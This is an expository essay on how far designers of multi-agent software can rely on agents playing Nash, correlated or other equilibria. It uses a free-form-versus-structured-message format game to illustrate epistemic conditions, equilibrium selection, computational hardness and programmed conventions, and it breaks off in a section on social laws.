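# How far designers can rely on agents following a chosen game-theoretic solution concept

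## What a solution concept is and what it means to rely on one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Game theorists describe such a situation as a game, which consists of a list of players, the actions available to each, and a number for each player, called its payoff, for every combination of actions. A solution concept is a formal rule that determines which ways of playing each game count as solutions. Game theorists use Nash equilibrium most, but Halpern (2011) warns in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that it has numerous problems.

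Builders of multi-agent systems, in which several programs act on one another, have borrowed these rules for decades. When one company's negotiation program meets another's, the two are in a game, even if nobody has written it down. The designer, meaning whoever builds or configures an agent, wants to predict how the encounter will go. The designer can write a solution concept into the agents, or can assume that the agents are rational and will arrive at the solution themselves. In either case, the designer relies on the concept by making later decisions that are correct only if the agents play as it specifies. Such decisions include how much capacity to buy, which errors to guard against, and whether to let the system run unattended.

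### The format game

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives an example. Two stakeholders must each choose a communication format for their negotiation agents, either free-form language (L) or structured messages (S). Player 1 has a powerful proprietary language model and does better with L. Player 2 runs a more limited open-source model, pays more to process language, and prefers S. If the formats differ, the agents cannot interact effectively and both sides lose. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

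| | Player 2: L | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1: S** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

This game has the structure of the textbook Battle of the Sexes, and we will call it the format game. The same table describes two agents that choose their own formats at the start of an encounter.

The payoffs are utilities, which need not be money. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), covered in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2009), justifies them by showing that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy a handful of consistency conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. Doubling all of player 1's payoffs, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent. Adding player 1's payoffs to player 2's therefore requires a further assumption that the two scales are comparable. A designer who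 fills in such a table is claiming that the agents pursue what the payoffs describe. If player 2's program instead pursues quick deals at any price, the table is wrong, and so is whatever the designer derives from it.

### From best response to equilibrium

A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and its value to an agent is its expected payoff, the average payoff weighted by how likely each outcome is. A best response is a strategy that maximizes an agent's expected payoff, given the other agents' strategies.

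Suppose player 2 chooses L with probability $q$. Player 1 then expects

$$\text{from L: } 5q - 2(1-q) = 7q - 2, \qquad \text{from S: } -2q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 5q.$$

L is the better choice whenever $q$ is above 5/12. Player 1 should therefore choose L even when it thinks player 2 is slightly more likely to choose S, because it values agreement on L more than agreement on S.

This calculation requires $q$, which an agent generally does not know, so Shoham and Leyton-Brown do not call best response a solution concept. In some games this difficulty disappears because an agent has a dominant strategy, which is a best response whatever the others do. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two internet users each choose between a correct implementation of TCP, which slows down when the network is congested, and a defective one, which does not. Each user has a delay of 1 millisecond if both run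 the correct version and 3 milliseconds if both run the defective one. If only one runs the defective version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. The defective version is better against either choice, so two rational users both install it and have delays of 3 milliseconds when they could have had 1. A dominant strategy is the easiest thing for a designer to rely on, because the agent needs no beliefs about the others. But the format game has no dominant strategies, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that they are rare in games that nobody designed to have them.

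Nash equilibrium gets rid of the unknown input differently, by requiring that all the strategies be best responses to one another at once. Write $s_i^*$ for agent $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ for the strategies of everyone else. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$ open to it,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*),$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such set of strategies, provided that players may mix.

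The format game has three equilibria. If both agents choose L, player 1 would fall from 5 to −2 by switching alone and player 2 from 3 to −2, so neither has a reason to switch. Both choosing S is an equilibrium for the same reason. In the third, both agents randomise. An agent will mix two actions only if they are equally good for it; otherwise it would do better to drop the worse one. Player 1's two expressions above are equal when $7q - 2 = 3 - 5q$, which gives $q = 5/12$. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 chooses L. Player 2 expects $3p - 2(1-p) = 5p - 2$ from L and $-2p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 7p$ from S, and these are equal when $p = 7/12$. So in the mixed equilibrium player 1 chooses L with probability 7/12, player 2 chooses it with probability 5/12, and each expects to earn 7 × 5/12 − 2 = 11/12.

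That is a poor result, since even the less favoured player gets 3 in either pure equilibrium. Under the mixed equilibrium, the formats clash with probability 37/72, slightly more than half the time, even though both agents are following Nash equilibrium exactly. A designer who leaves out error handling because "the agents will play an equilibrium" has overlooked these clashes, as well as the separate question of which of the three equilibria the agents will play.

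The mixed equilibrium is also fragile because it is a weak equilibrium. When player 2 chooses L with probability 5/12, player 1 earns 11/12 from L, from S and from any mixture of them, so its own payoff gives it no reason to keep to 7/12. If it drifts to 0.6, player 2 expects 1 from L and 0.8 from S, and should choose L every time. The two pure equilibria are strict, meaning that each agent's strategy is its only best response, and it remains so after small changes in the other agent's behaviour.

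A 7/12 probability of choosing L can describe different behavior in a running system. Shoham and Leyton-Brown list several readings. The agent may draw a random number, or it may choose deterministically, in which case 7/12 is how likely everyone else thinks it is to choose L. The figure can also be the share of rounds in which the agent chooses L over many rounds, or the share of agents in a large population that always choose L. An agent that repeats a fixed cycle of seven Ls and five Ss has exactly the right long-run frequency, but a partner that notices the cycle can match every move, which would benefit both in the format game. Anyone who wants to check from logs whether an agent complies has to choose a reading first.

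Programs that compute or learn their strategies usually end up near a Nash equilibrium rather than exactly at one. An approximate equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain more than a small stated amount by deviating alone. Suppose player 1 always chooses L and player 2 chooses L 99 times in 100. Player 2 earns 2.95 on average and could earn 3 by always choosing L, so the pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05.

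Aumann proposed the other relative, correlated equilibrium, which adds an outside signal. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can expect to gain by disobeying when the others obey. In the format game, as Madmon and Tennenholtz show, the mediator can flip a fair coin and recommend L to both players or S to both. If player 1 hears "L", it knows that player 2 has heard the same, so it earns 5 by obeying and −2 by disobeying. If it hears "S", it earns 3 by obeying and −2 by disobeying. It obeys both times, and so does player 2. Each earns 4 on average, compared with 11/12 in the mixed equilibrium, and neither player always gets the smaller payoff. A weaker version, coarse correlated equilibrium, requires only that no agent can expect to gain by committing to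 one fixed action before it hears its recommendation. It comes up mostly with learning agents, which researchers often judge by their regret, meaning how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight.

### Predicting, prescribing and testing for stability

A designer who writes "the agents play the Nash equilibrium" may be predicting what the agents will do, recommending what they should do, or reporting the result of a check. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that researchers on multi-agent learning were pursuing several different agendas and seldom said which, and they distinguished five. They were writing about learning rules, but most of their distinctions also apply to solution concepts in general.

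A solution concept can serve as a forecast. Madmon and Tennenholtz, for example, use Nash equilibrium as their benchmark prediction of which agents rational stakeholders will deploy. Shoham and colleagues place prediction in the descriptive agenda, which asks how people, animals or organisations actually behave and supports its claims with observation, typically in a laboratory. They suspected that theorists sometimes rushed to prove that a learning process converges to equilibrium without first giving reasons to think that anyone learns that way. The assumption that people optimise perfectly is plainly false in hard games. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) points out that nobody knows the equilibrium strategy for chess. Nobody has programmed it into a computer either, so the limit applies to machines as well as people.

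Recommendations need a different defence, namely that an agent which follows the concept does well. Shoham and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium is to choose each throw with probability one third. They observe that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments are never equilibrium players, and that the winner of a 495-person tournament in Toronto in October 2005 said he read his competitors' minds. They acknowledge that the example is partly humorous, and it is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who randomises evenly wins half of the decided matches against any opponent, so in a plain knockout that player has about one chance in five hundred, the same as an average entrant. Improving on those odds requires exploiting weak opponents, which the equilibrium strategy cannot do. Shoham and colleagues also say that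 equilibria become more instructive as the game gets simpler and the repetition longer, and that approximate equilibria gave real guidance to builders of poker programs.

Even a dominant strategy is good advice only for the game as written. In another of their examples, the row player can choose Up or Down. Down is dominant because it earns 2 if the column player chooses Left and 4 if Right, while Up earns 1 and 3. But the column player prefers Left against Down and Right against Up. If the two play repeatedly and the row player always chooses Down, a column player who notices the pattern will settle on Left, and the row player gets 2 a round. If the row player always chooses Up instead, the column player can learn to choose Right, and the row player gets 3. A designer who considers only a single round would choose Down and end up with a third less per round.

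The check for stability tests whether anyone could gain by replacing just one of a given set of decision procedures (programs, trained policies or prompted models that determine what each agent does). Shoham and colleagues call this agenda normative, although it gives no advice. They ask, for instance, whether fictitious play, which best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, and Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of what its own actions earn, are in equilibrium with each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The check applies only to the whole set. In the format game, two programs that always choose L pass it, and so do two that always choose S. A pair with one of each fails, although each program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself.

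### What the designer controls

Which of these uses matters depends on how much of the system the designer controls. If the designer controls all the agents, equilibrium is close to irrelevant. Shoham and colleagues cover this case in their cooperative prescriptive agenda, in which engineers divide control of a system among local controllers that share a goal. They write that equilibrium analysis rarely has a role there because "the agents have no freedom to deviate from the prescribed algorithm." In the TCP example, an operator who installs the software on both machines installs the correct version twice and gets the 1 millisecond delay, even though that outcome is not an equilibrium. The remaining engineering questions are whether the joint policy achieves enough and how much computation and communication it requires.

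Most companies that deploy an agent into a market control only that agent. Shoham and colleagues describe the task as designing an effective agent for an environment that contains other agents, and they say that convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in itself. The designer needs a good estimate of how the opponents will behave. If 60 per cent of the programs that player 1's agent will meet can handle only structured messages and the rest choose L, then $q$ is 0.4, S earns 1.0 on average and L earns 0.8. The agent should therefore choose S, even though both choosing L is also an equilibrium and the one player 1 prefers. When every stakeholder chooses an agent in light of the others' choices, choosing an agent is itself a game, which Madmon and Tennenholtz study as the agent-design game.

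A platform designer controls only the rules, payments or information of the interaction. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) addresses this problem for negotiating machines that belong to different owners. It separates the protocol, which fixes the deals that agents can propose and the order of offers and counter-offers, from the strategy, which each agent's own designer chooses. The distinction is like that between the rules for moving chess pieces and the way a player decides on the next move. A platform designer can publish a recommended strategy along with the protocol but cannot install it in the agents. The paper therefore uses stability as a criterion, meaning that once the strategies are public, no company should have an incentive to build a more manipulative agent. Stability matters most in open systems, where new agents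 keep arriving with goals that nobody foresaw. The platform designer depends on the solution concept here because the other designers' self-interest is the main thing that keeps their agents following the recommended strategy.

### The programmed player

Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave a reason to expect software to behave like the players of game theory, even though people often do not. In the theory, a player adopts rules of behaviour before the game starts, and those rules entirely control its responses from then on. They call this player "an imperfect model of human behavior, but one that is quite appropriate for computers." A program follows its rules throughout the game, whereas people may change their minds or lose their nerve halfway through.

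The argument is sound, but it assumes that the program stays in charge from start to finish. A program that learns can meet this assumption, because a fixed learning rule is a strategy for the repeated game; as Shoham and colleagues remark, most strategies for repeated games embody a learning rule. The assumption fails if a user overrides the agent in mid-negotiation or a vendor updates the underlying model between rounds. It also helps a good deal if somebody can state the strategy, which in 1996 a programmer had usually written out. A prompted language model has a strategy in the limited sense that its weights, prompt and sampling settings yield some distribution over actions in each situation, but nobody wrote that distribution down, and its designer may learn what it is only by running the model.

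More importantly, Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remark concerns whether an agent has a strategy, not whether the strategy is good. A program that chooses S against every partner fits their description of the idealised player as well as one that solves for equilibria. Pre-programming makes an agent consistent, but it does not ensure that the agent's choices are best responses or that the program pursues the payoffs in the designer's table. In their setting, the rationality comes from the separate, self-interested designers, who will replace a program that does badly. A platform designer who adopts this argument is therefore relying on the agents' designers to know what game their agents are in and to notice when a different program would earn more.

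## What rational agents must know before they play an equilibrium

If the agents' designers have done this work, each agent in the format game knows the payoff table, pursues the payoffs in it, and chooses a best response to whatever it expects the other agent to do. The two may still not play a Nash equilibrium. Rationality only requires an agent's choice to fit its own expectations. An equilibrium also requires those expectations to match what the other agent does, and a rational agent's expectations can be wrong.

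### What rationality alone rules out

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what agents' rationality implies about their choices. Bernheim assumes that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that the agents are rational, all of them know this, all know that all know it, and so on without end. A strategy is rationalizable if an agent could choose it under that assumption. The agent needs a belief about the other agent's choice that makes the strategy a best response. Each choice it thinks possible for the other must itself be a best response to something the other might believe, and the same test applies at every further level of belief about belief.

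In the format game every action passes. Player 1 can justify L by expecting L from player 2, and can justify that expectation by supposing that player 2 expects L from player 1. These two steps repeat for ever. The same reasoning justifies S, and it works for player 2 as well. Since each agent forms its beliefs separately, all four outcomes can occur:

| Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects | Choices | Payoffs |
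|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | L, L | 5, 3 |
| L | S | L, S | −2, −2 |
| S | L | S, L | −2, −2 |
| S | S | S, S | 3, 5 |

When the formats clash, neither agent has reasoned badly. Each is rational and believes the other is too, but guessed wrong about which format the other would use. So knowing that the agents are rational, even when this is common knowledge among them, doesn't help a designer decide whether to write error handling for clashes.

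In other games, rationality does narrow the outcomes. Dekel and Gul's *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* restates the 1984 result as a procedure that deletes every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do, then repeats this in the smaller game until no such strategy remains. In the game from Shoham and colleagues in which Down is dominant, the procedure first deletes the row player's Up. The column player then earns 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so Right is deleted too, and the only remaining outcome is Down and Left. In the format game the procedure deletes nothing, because neither agent has a dominated action.

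Having only one equilibrium in a game does little to ensure that rational agents play it. Bernheim gives a two-player example with four strategies each, in which the only equilibrium is for both to play their second strategy and earn 3. Yet their first and third strategies are also rationalizable. Player A plays its first strategy because it expects B's third. B would play its third if it expected A's third, A would play its third if it expected B's first, and B would play its first if it expected A's first, which returns to the start of the chain. If both players stick to their first and third strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5, more than in equilibrium.

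Bernheim doesn't claim that such beliefs are likely. If the players talk beforehand and agree on an equilibrium, he thinks they will normally keep to it, although one of them could still rationally break the agreement because it expects the other to. His point is that the expectation of equilibrium play is a psychological hypothesis that needs its own support. He also denies that repetition supplies this support, since a repeated game is just a larger game in which each player again picks a strategy without seeing the others'. (Whether programs that learn as they play reach an equilibrium anyway is a separate matter.)

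### Knowing what the others expect

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) first show that agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if every agent is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. This is because each agent is best-responding to what the others actually do. The agents don't need to know anything about one another's payoffs or rationality.

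An agent usually has only a conjecture, a probability distribution over what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that two agents' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each agent knows both payoff functions and both conjectures, and knows that both agents are rational. Knowing something here means assigning it probability 1. This mutual knowledge is enough, so neither agent has to know that the other knows.

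The format game shows why the theorem holds. Suppose player 1 expects L and player 2 expects S, and player 1 then learns what player 2 expects. Player 1 knows player 2's payoffs and knows that player 2 is rational, so it can work out that player 2 will choose S and can no longer expect L. In general, any action that one agent thinks the other might take must be a best response to the other's conjecture, and conjectures with this property are an equilibrium.

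The theorem covers agents' conjectures but not their actions, which limits its use to designers. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose L with probability 5/12, player 2 thinks that player 1 will choose L with probability 7/12, and both know all this. These conjectures form the mixed equilibrium and leave each agent indifferent between its actions. Player 1 may then rationally choose L while player 2 rationally chooses S, so the formats clash even though every condition of the theorem holds.

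With three or more agents, the conditions are much stronger. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge, and the agents must share a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Under these conditions, all the other agents agree about what each agent will do, and the conjectures form an equilibrium.

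One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows how the weaker conditions fail. Two agents each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A third agent can take a sure 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the choices match and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium the first two randomise evenly and independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third agent takes the 2. But if the third agent thinks the others will match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25 and the agent should take it. It can believe this while agreeing with everybody else that each of the two is equally likely to choose heads or tails. In the example all three share a prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and each knows the others' conjectures. They are still not in equilibrium, because the conjectures are not common knowledge. An agent could easily come to believe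 that two programs running on the same underlying model are correlated in this way.

Aumann and Brandenburger stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Agents can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little. But a designer who wants a reason to expect one has to ask which of the conditions can realistically be met.

- **Payoffs.** A platform designer can publish the fees and penalties that it sets itself. It can't publish what it doesn't know, and player 2's dislike of free-form language comes from processing costs that its owner may prefer to keep private.
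- **Rationality.** Someone would have to test or inspect each agent and make the results available to the others. A claim by the agent's owner is not enough to give the others probability 1.
- **Conjectures.** Aumann and Brandenburger offer the case of a car buyer who knows the statistics that the salesman has on customers' bargaining behaviour, and so knows what he expects of her. A platform could likewise publish how often each type of agent has chosen each format. This works only if the agents really do base their expectations on the published figures.
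- **Common knowledge and a common prior.** A public record that all agents visibly consult comes close to making something common knowledge. Private messages don't. A common prior is easy to install in agents that one designer builds, and hard to arrange for anyone else's.

It is often easier to design for the case in which the agents know each other's choices. If a protocol makes player 1 commit publicly to a format before player 2 chooses, player 2 needs to know only its own payoffs to follow. However, this changes the game. If player 1 foresees that player 2 will follow, it announces L and gets the payoff of 5, so whoever sets the order of moves also determines which player does better.

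Dekel and Gul have some doubts about Nash equilibrium in two-person games because these foundations require mutually certain conjectures. They have serious doubts about it in larger games because of the combination of assumptions required there. Their caution seems right for software that separate companies deploy.

### Assuming a common prior

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, proves that if agents share a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given its information, then the distribution of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. The agents need not know each other's conjectures. They also need no mediator, because whatever private information leads each agent to its choice serves as the mediator's signal.

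This gives the designer something definite. Write $p_{LS}$ for the probability that player 1 chooses L and player 2 chooses S, and so on for the other outcomes. When player 1 chooses L, it does 7 better than it would with S if player 2 has also chosen L, and 5 worse if player 2 has chosen S. L is therefore a best response only if $7p_{LL} \ge 5p_{LS}$. The same reasoning for player 1's other action and for player 2 gives three more conditions:

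$$5p_{SS} \ge 7p_{SL}, \qquad 5p_{LL} \ge 7p_{SL}, \qquad 7p_{SS} \ge 5p_{LS}.$$

So $p_{LS}$ is at most 7/5 of the smaller of $p_{LL}$ and $p_{SS}$, and $p_{SL}$ is at most 5/7 of it. Together, the two kinds of clash have at most 37/35 of the total probability of agreement, so clashes happen at most 37 times in 72, which is the rate in the mixed equilibrium. Aumann's assumptions therefore allow agents that clash slightly more than half the time, though not agents that always clash.

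Without the common prior, even this bound no longer holds. Player 1 can be sure of L and player 2 sure of S, and they will clash whenever they hold these beliefs. Aumann's example of how little then remains is a zero-sum game in which each player rationally expects to win 3. He defends the common prior by arguing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He also argues that it makes sense to ask an expert for an unbiased probability, whereas tastes are personal.

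The main objection is to the stage at which the agents are supposed to have held the prior. Dekel and Gul point out that an agent at that stage would not yet know its own strategy, and perhaps not even whether it is rational. Usually there was no such stage. Theorists construct it afterwards to describe what the agents believe about each other's beliefs, and it includes states that every agent knows to be false. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023) similarly argues that if the model merely describes beliefs about beliefs, the prior stage is meaningless, and if the prior is real, the theory is no longer Bayesian in the sense that Aumann claims.

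Dekel and Gul do accept priors where there was a real earlier stage, as when an auction draws its bidders from a population with a known distribution of preferences. Software sometimes meets this standard better than people do. A designer creates such a stage by giving several agents the same prior and then feeding them different data, but there is no such stage when two companies train their agents separately.

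### Choosing among equilibria

Even agents that are sure to play some equilibrium have to settle on the same one. In the format game, player 1 may play its part of one pure equilibrium while player 2 plays its part of the other. Bernheim borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without arranging a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists go to the Empire State Building. But if a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, the native can't tell which place to choose.

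Harsanyi and Selten proposed two criteria that don't rely on habits in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance takes account of how much a player loses by being wrong about the other player. Between two pure equilibria in a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of what each player would lose by deviating from it alone.

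Payoff dominance and risk dominance can disagree. In a modified format game, free-form language (L) always earns an agent 4, because any partner can make some sense of it, while structured messages (S) earn 5 if both agents use them and −2 otherwise. Both choosing S is payoff dominant, since each agent gets 5 instead of 4. But an agent that switches alone loses 1 if both were choosing S and 6 if both were choosing L, so the products of the two agents' losses are 1 and 36, and both choosing L is risk dominant. An agent should choose S only if it is more than 6/7 sure that the other will. Harsanyi and Selten let payoff dominance decide in such cases, which is good advice only for agents that trust each other to follow it.

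In the original format game, neither criterion selects an equilibrium. Player 1 prefers one pure equilibrium and player 2 the other, so neither is payoff dominant. The deviation losses are 7 and 5 if both choose L, and 5 and 7 if both choose S, so both products are 35. These ties arise because the game stays the same if one swaps both the players and the formats. Any rule that ignores the names of the players and actions must therefore treat the two pure equilibria alike, so it can select only the mixed equilibrium, in which each agent earns 11/12.

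A small change in the payoffs breaks the tie. If player 2 gets −3 from a clash instead of −2, the products become 42 for L and 40 for S, so L is risk dominant. If player 1 gets the −3 instead, S is risk dominant. Risk dominance disfavors whichever agent has more to lose from a clash. The result here depends on a single point of utility that the designers can probably only guess at, so two designers who estimate the payoffs slightly differently can apply the same criterion and get opposite answers.

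A criterion for selecting an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that agents will use it. Bernheim remarks that even a technique that always isolated a single equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, relevant only if the players already found that equilibrium salient. A designer who controls every agent can avoid this problem by programming the same selection rule into all of them.

### Finding an equilibrium

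So far we have assumed that agents have unlimited time to think. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no fast way of finding one. In the mid-2000s Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng extended the result to games with only two players.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node where a path begins, the path must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. Following the links will find one, but the number of nodes may be exponential in the size of the problem's description. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class. A fast algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time grows only as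 a polynomial in the size of the game, would therefore yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

Nobody has found an algorithm that quickly computes an exact equilibrium in every game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, no collection of agents can quickly reach an exact equilibrium in every game either, since otherwise simulating the agents would be a quick way to compute one. This counts against the idea that competition will always lead agents to the equilibrium the designer could not compute.

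The result concerns the worst case as games grow, so a particular game may still be easy. A few lines of algebra solve the format game, and linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising under linear constraints, solves two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem is about close approximations, because with three or more players the exact probabilities may be irrational numbers. It doesn't cover loose approximations, which can be easier to find. A designer who wants the equilibrium with the highest total payoff faces a still harder problem, which is NP-hard even for two players.

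Correlated equilibria are easier to compute. Aumann notes that one can write down the inequalities that define them, as with the four for the format game above. These are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium, or the one with the highest total payoff, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, so the probability of each outcome is a product of separate unknowns and the problem is no longer linear. Even for correlated equilibria, the payoff table can be too large to work with, since 30 agents with two actions each give it more than a billion cells.

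### Agents that cannot play every strategy

Nash's guarantee also assumes that every agent can play any mixed strategy, but real agents often can't. In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, Bowling and Veloso (2004) consider both physical limits, such as a robot's poor traction or inability to tell two situations apart, and limits that designers impose to make learning tractable, such as a simplified set of policies. They ask whether an equilibrium still exists when each agent best-responds using only the strategies available to it.

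Bowling and Veloso prove that when agents are limited in which strategies they can play, there may be no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if both agents can play only deterministically, each throw loses to some other throw, so at least one agent can always do better by changing its throw. This is a practical problem because Q-learning is limited to deterministic policies. Programs that learn best responses can settle against each other only at an equilibrium, so they can't settle if the limits leave none. Bowling and Veloso also give conditions under which equilibria still exist, and three classes of games and limitations that meet them. A designer who simplifies an agent's strategies therefore needs to check that an equilibrium still exists before relying on one.

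Limits on an agent's program can help. The format game still has both of its pure equilibria when the agents play deterministically. But if player 2's program can produce only structured messages, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose S. This removes the selection problem, and player 2 gets its preferred outcome because its program is less capable.

### When the only equilibrium is a poor forecast

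Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players randomise evenly. Anyone can compute it and a program can easily play it, but the tournament winners that Shoham and colleagues describe didn't. Rationality didn't require them to, because every throw is rationalizable: rock is the best response to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock. If an opponent throws rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two 30 per cent each, paper wins four times in ten and loses three. A player who expects such habits should try to exploit them, and a player who expects others to do so should try to anticipate their throws.

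The tournament game is also far larger than the nine-cell table suggests. Most matches in the Toronto tournament consisted of several short sets, so players could react to earlier throws. For just three throws, there are 3⁹¹ complete deterministic plans, a number with 44 digits, because each plan must include a response to every possible history of both players' throws. Shoham and colleagues argue that nobody considers the whole strategy space of a game like this, and that equilibria therefore lose much of their value as predictions and as advice.

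They limit the warning to complex games. They believe that two players who played rock-paper-scissors against each other for long enough would tend towards the equilibrium, especially if both were computer programs, which can easily randomize their moves. This is a judgement rather than a theorem, but it is plausible, because an opponent can exploit any lasting habit, so a player with one loses a little in every round. Two agents that have never met and play only once have no chance to correct their play in this way.

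## Writing the solution concept into the agents

A designer who controls every agent can program the solution into them directly, without waiting for them to learn it or form the right beliefs about each other. But "play the Nash equilibrium" is not a complete specification. The programs must specify a model of the game, a solution concept, a rule for selecting among solutions, a method for computing the selected solution, and a way to carry it out. If two agents differ in any of these, their actions can conflict even though each agent does exactly what its programmer intended.

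### The five parts of a programmed procedure

The model of the game includes the players, their actions and payoffs, and which player each agent is. Suppose the rule in the format game is to play the pure equilibrium that player 1 prefers, and each agent's configuration file lists that agent as player 1, with its own payoffs. Then the agent with the proprietary language model chooses L, the other chooses S, and their formats never match.

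Agents can also apply different solution concepts to the same model. Suppose player 1's program plays its part of the equilibrium in which both choose L, while player 2's program uses maximin, which picks the strategy with the best guaranteed expected payoff. Player 2's program then chooses L with probability 7/12, which gives it an expected payoff of 11/12 whichever format player 1 uses. The two programs therefore choose different formats with probability 5/12.

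The selection rule matters whenever the concept allows several solutions. It is especially important in the format game, discussed separately below.

Even with a good selection rule, differences in computation can lead agents to different equilibria. Many algorithms stop at the first equilibrium they find, which depends on where they start, so two correct solvers may return different equilibria of the same game. In the format game, risk dominance ends in a tie, so a rounding difference in the payoffs on two machines could lead one agent to choose L and the other S. The simplest remedy is to solve the game once and give each agent its part of the result.

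Agents can still make mistakes in execution after that. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) describes two agents that each move left or right and earn 1 if they end up in the same place. Each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. Even if both agents always aim left, they end up together 82 per cent of the time (0.81 for two successes plus 0.01 for two failures). With the same error rate in the format game, two agents aiming for L would average 3.72 and 2.12 instead of 5 and 3.

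Random choices need particular care because the mixed equilibrium requires the agents to randomise independently, and two copies of a program that start from the same seed will draw the same numbers. If player 1 chooses L when the draw is below 7/12 and player 2 when it is below 5/12, they clash one time in six, and each earns 3 on average instead of 11/12. This bug happens to help them, but in rock-paper-scissors an opponent with the same seed could predict every throw.

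### Selecting an equilibrium by convention

Suppose the designer specifies everything except the selection rule, so each agent picks one of the two pure equilibria at random and plays its part in it. The four outcomes are equally likely, so each agent's expected payoff is (5 + 3 − 2 − 2)/4 = 1. This payoff is slightly better than in the mixed equilibrium, but picking at random isn't an equilibrium, since player 1 could earn 1.5 by always choosing L.

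A shared ordering of the equilibria fixes this. If both programs list the L equilibrium first and play the first item on the list, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 3. If the designer wants to treat the players equally, both programs can read the same coin flip, which replaces the mediator and again gives each player 4 on average. They could also alternate, with L in odd rounds and S in even ones. That gives the same average without a coin, but if one agent restarts and its count is off by one, the two will clash in every round after that. All three rules yield a total of 8 per round when they work, so a designer who cares only about the total should probably use the ordering, which has the fewest ways to fail.

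Boutilier treats such rules as conventions. He studies fully cooperative games, in which all agents share one utility function. The agents can easily find all the joint actions with the highest expected payoff, but they still have to settle on one. Boutilier says they can do this through communication, learning or convention. A convention restricts the agents to some of the optimal joint actions, as the rule of driving on the right does. It also saves computation, because agents that instead keep revising their beliefs about each other have to work out a best response at every encounter. A run of bad luck can also lead those agents away from an equilibrium they had already reached.

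Conventions can also be local. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) breaks a long task into a separate one-shot game for each situation the agents may face, with the long-term value of each outcome as its payoff. If the agents coordinate in every game, they carry out an optimal plan for the whole task. The paper discusses both imposing and learning conventions for these games.

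However, those long-term values are right only if the agents will coordinate later. A task that leads to the format game is worth a total of 8 to agents with a convention but only 2 to agents that pick at random, so the latter should prefer a safe alternative worth 5. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999) handles this by including the state of the coordination mechanism in the planning problem, so that agents can consider their prospects of coordinating before they commit to a course of action.

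### Social laws

Dictating every action becomes impractical when the system is large or keeps changing. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer would have to consider every interaction among the robots, and might have to reprogram all of them whenever one arrived or left. Without constraints, the robots would have to negotiate at every step or keep appealing to a central controller.

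Shoham and Tennenholtz's compromise is a social law, which forbids some actions in some situations. Formally, it is a set of pairs, each with an action and a condition under which no agent may take it. Each programmer plans freely with the remaining actions and assumes that everyone else obeys the law too.

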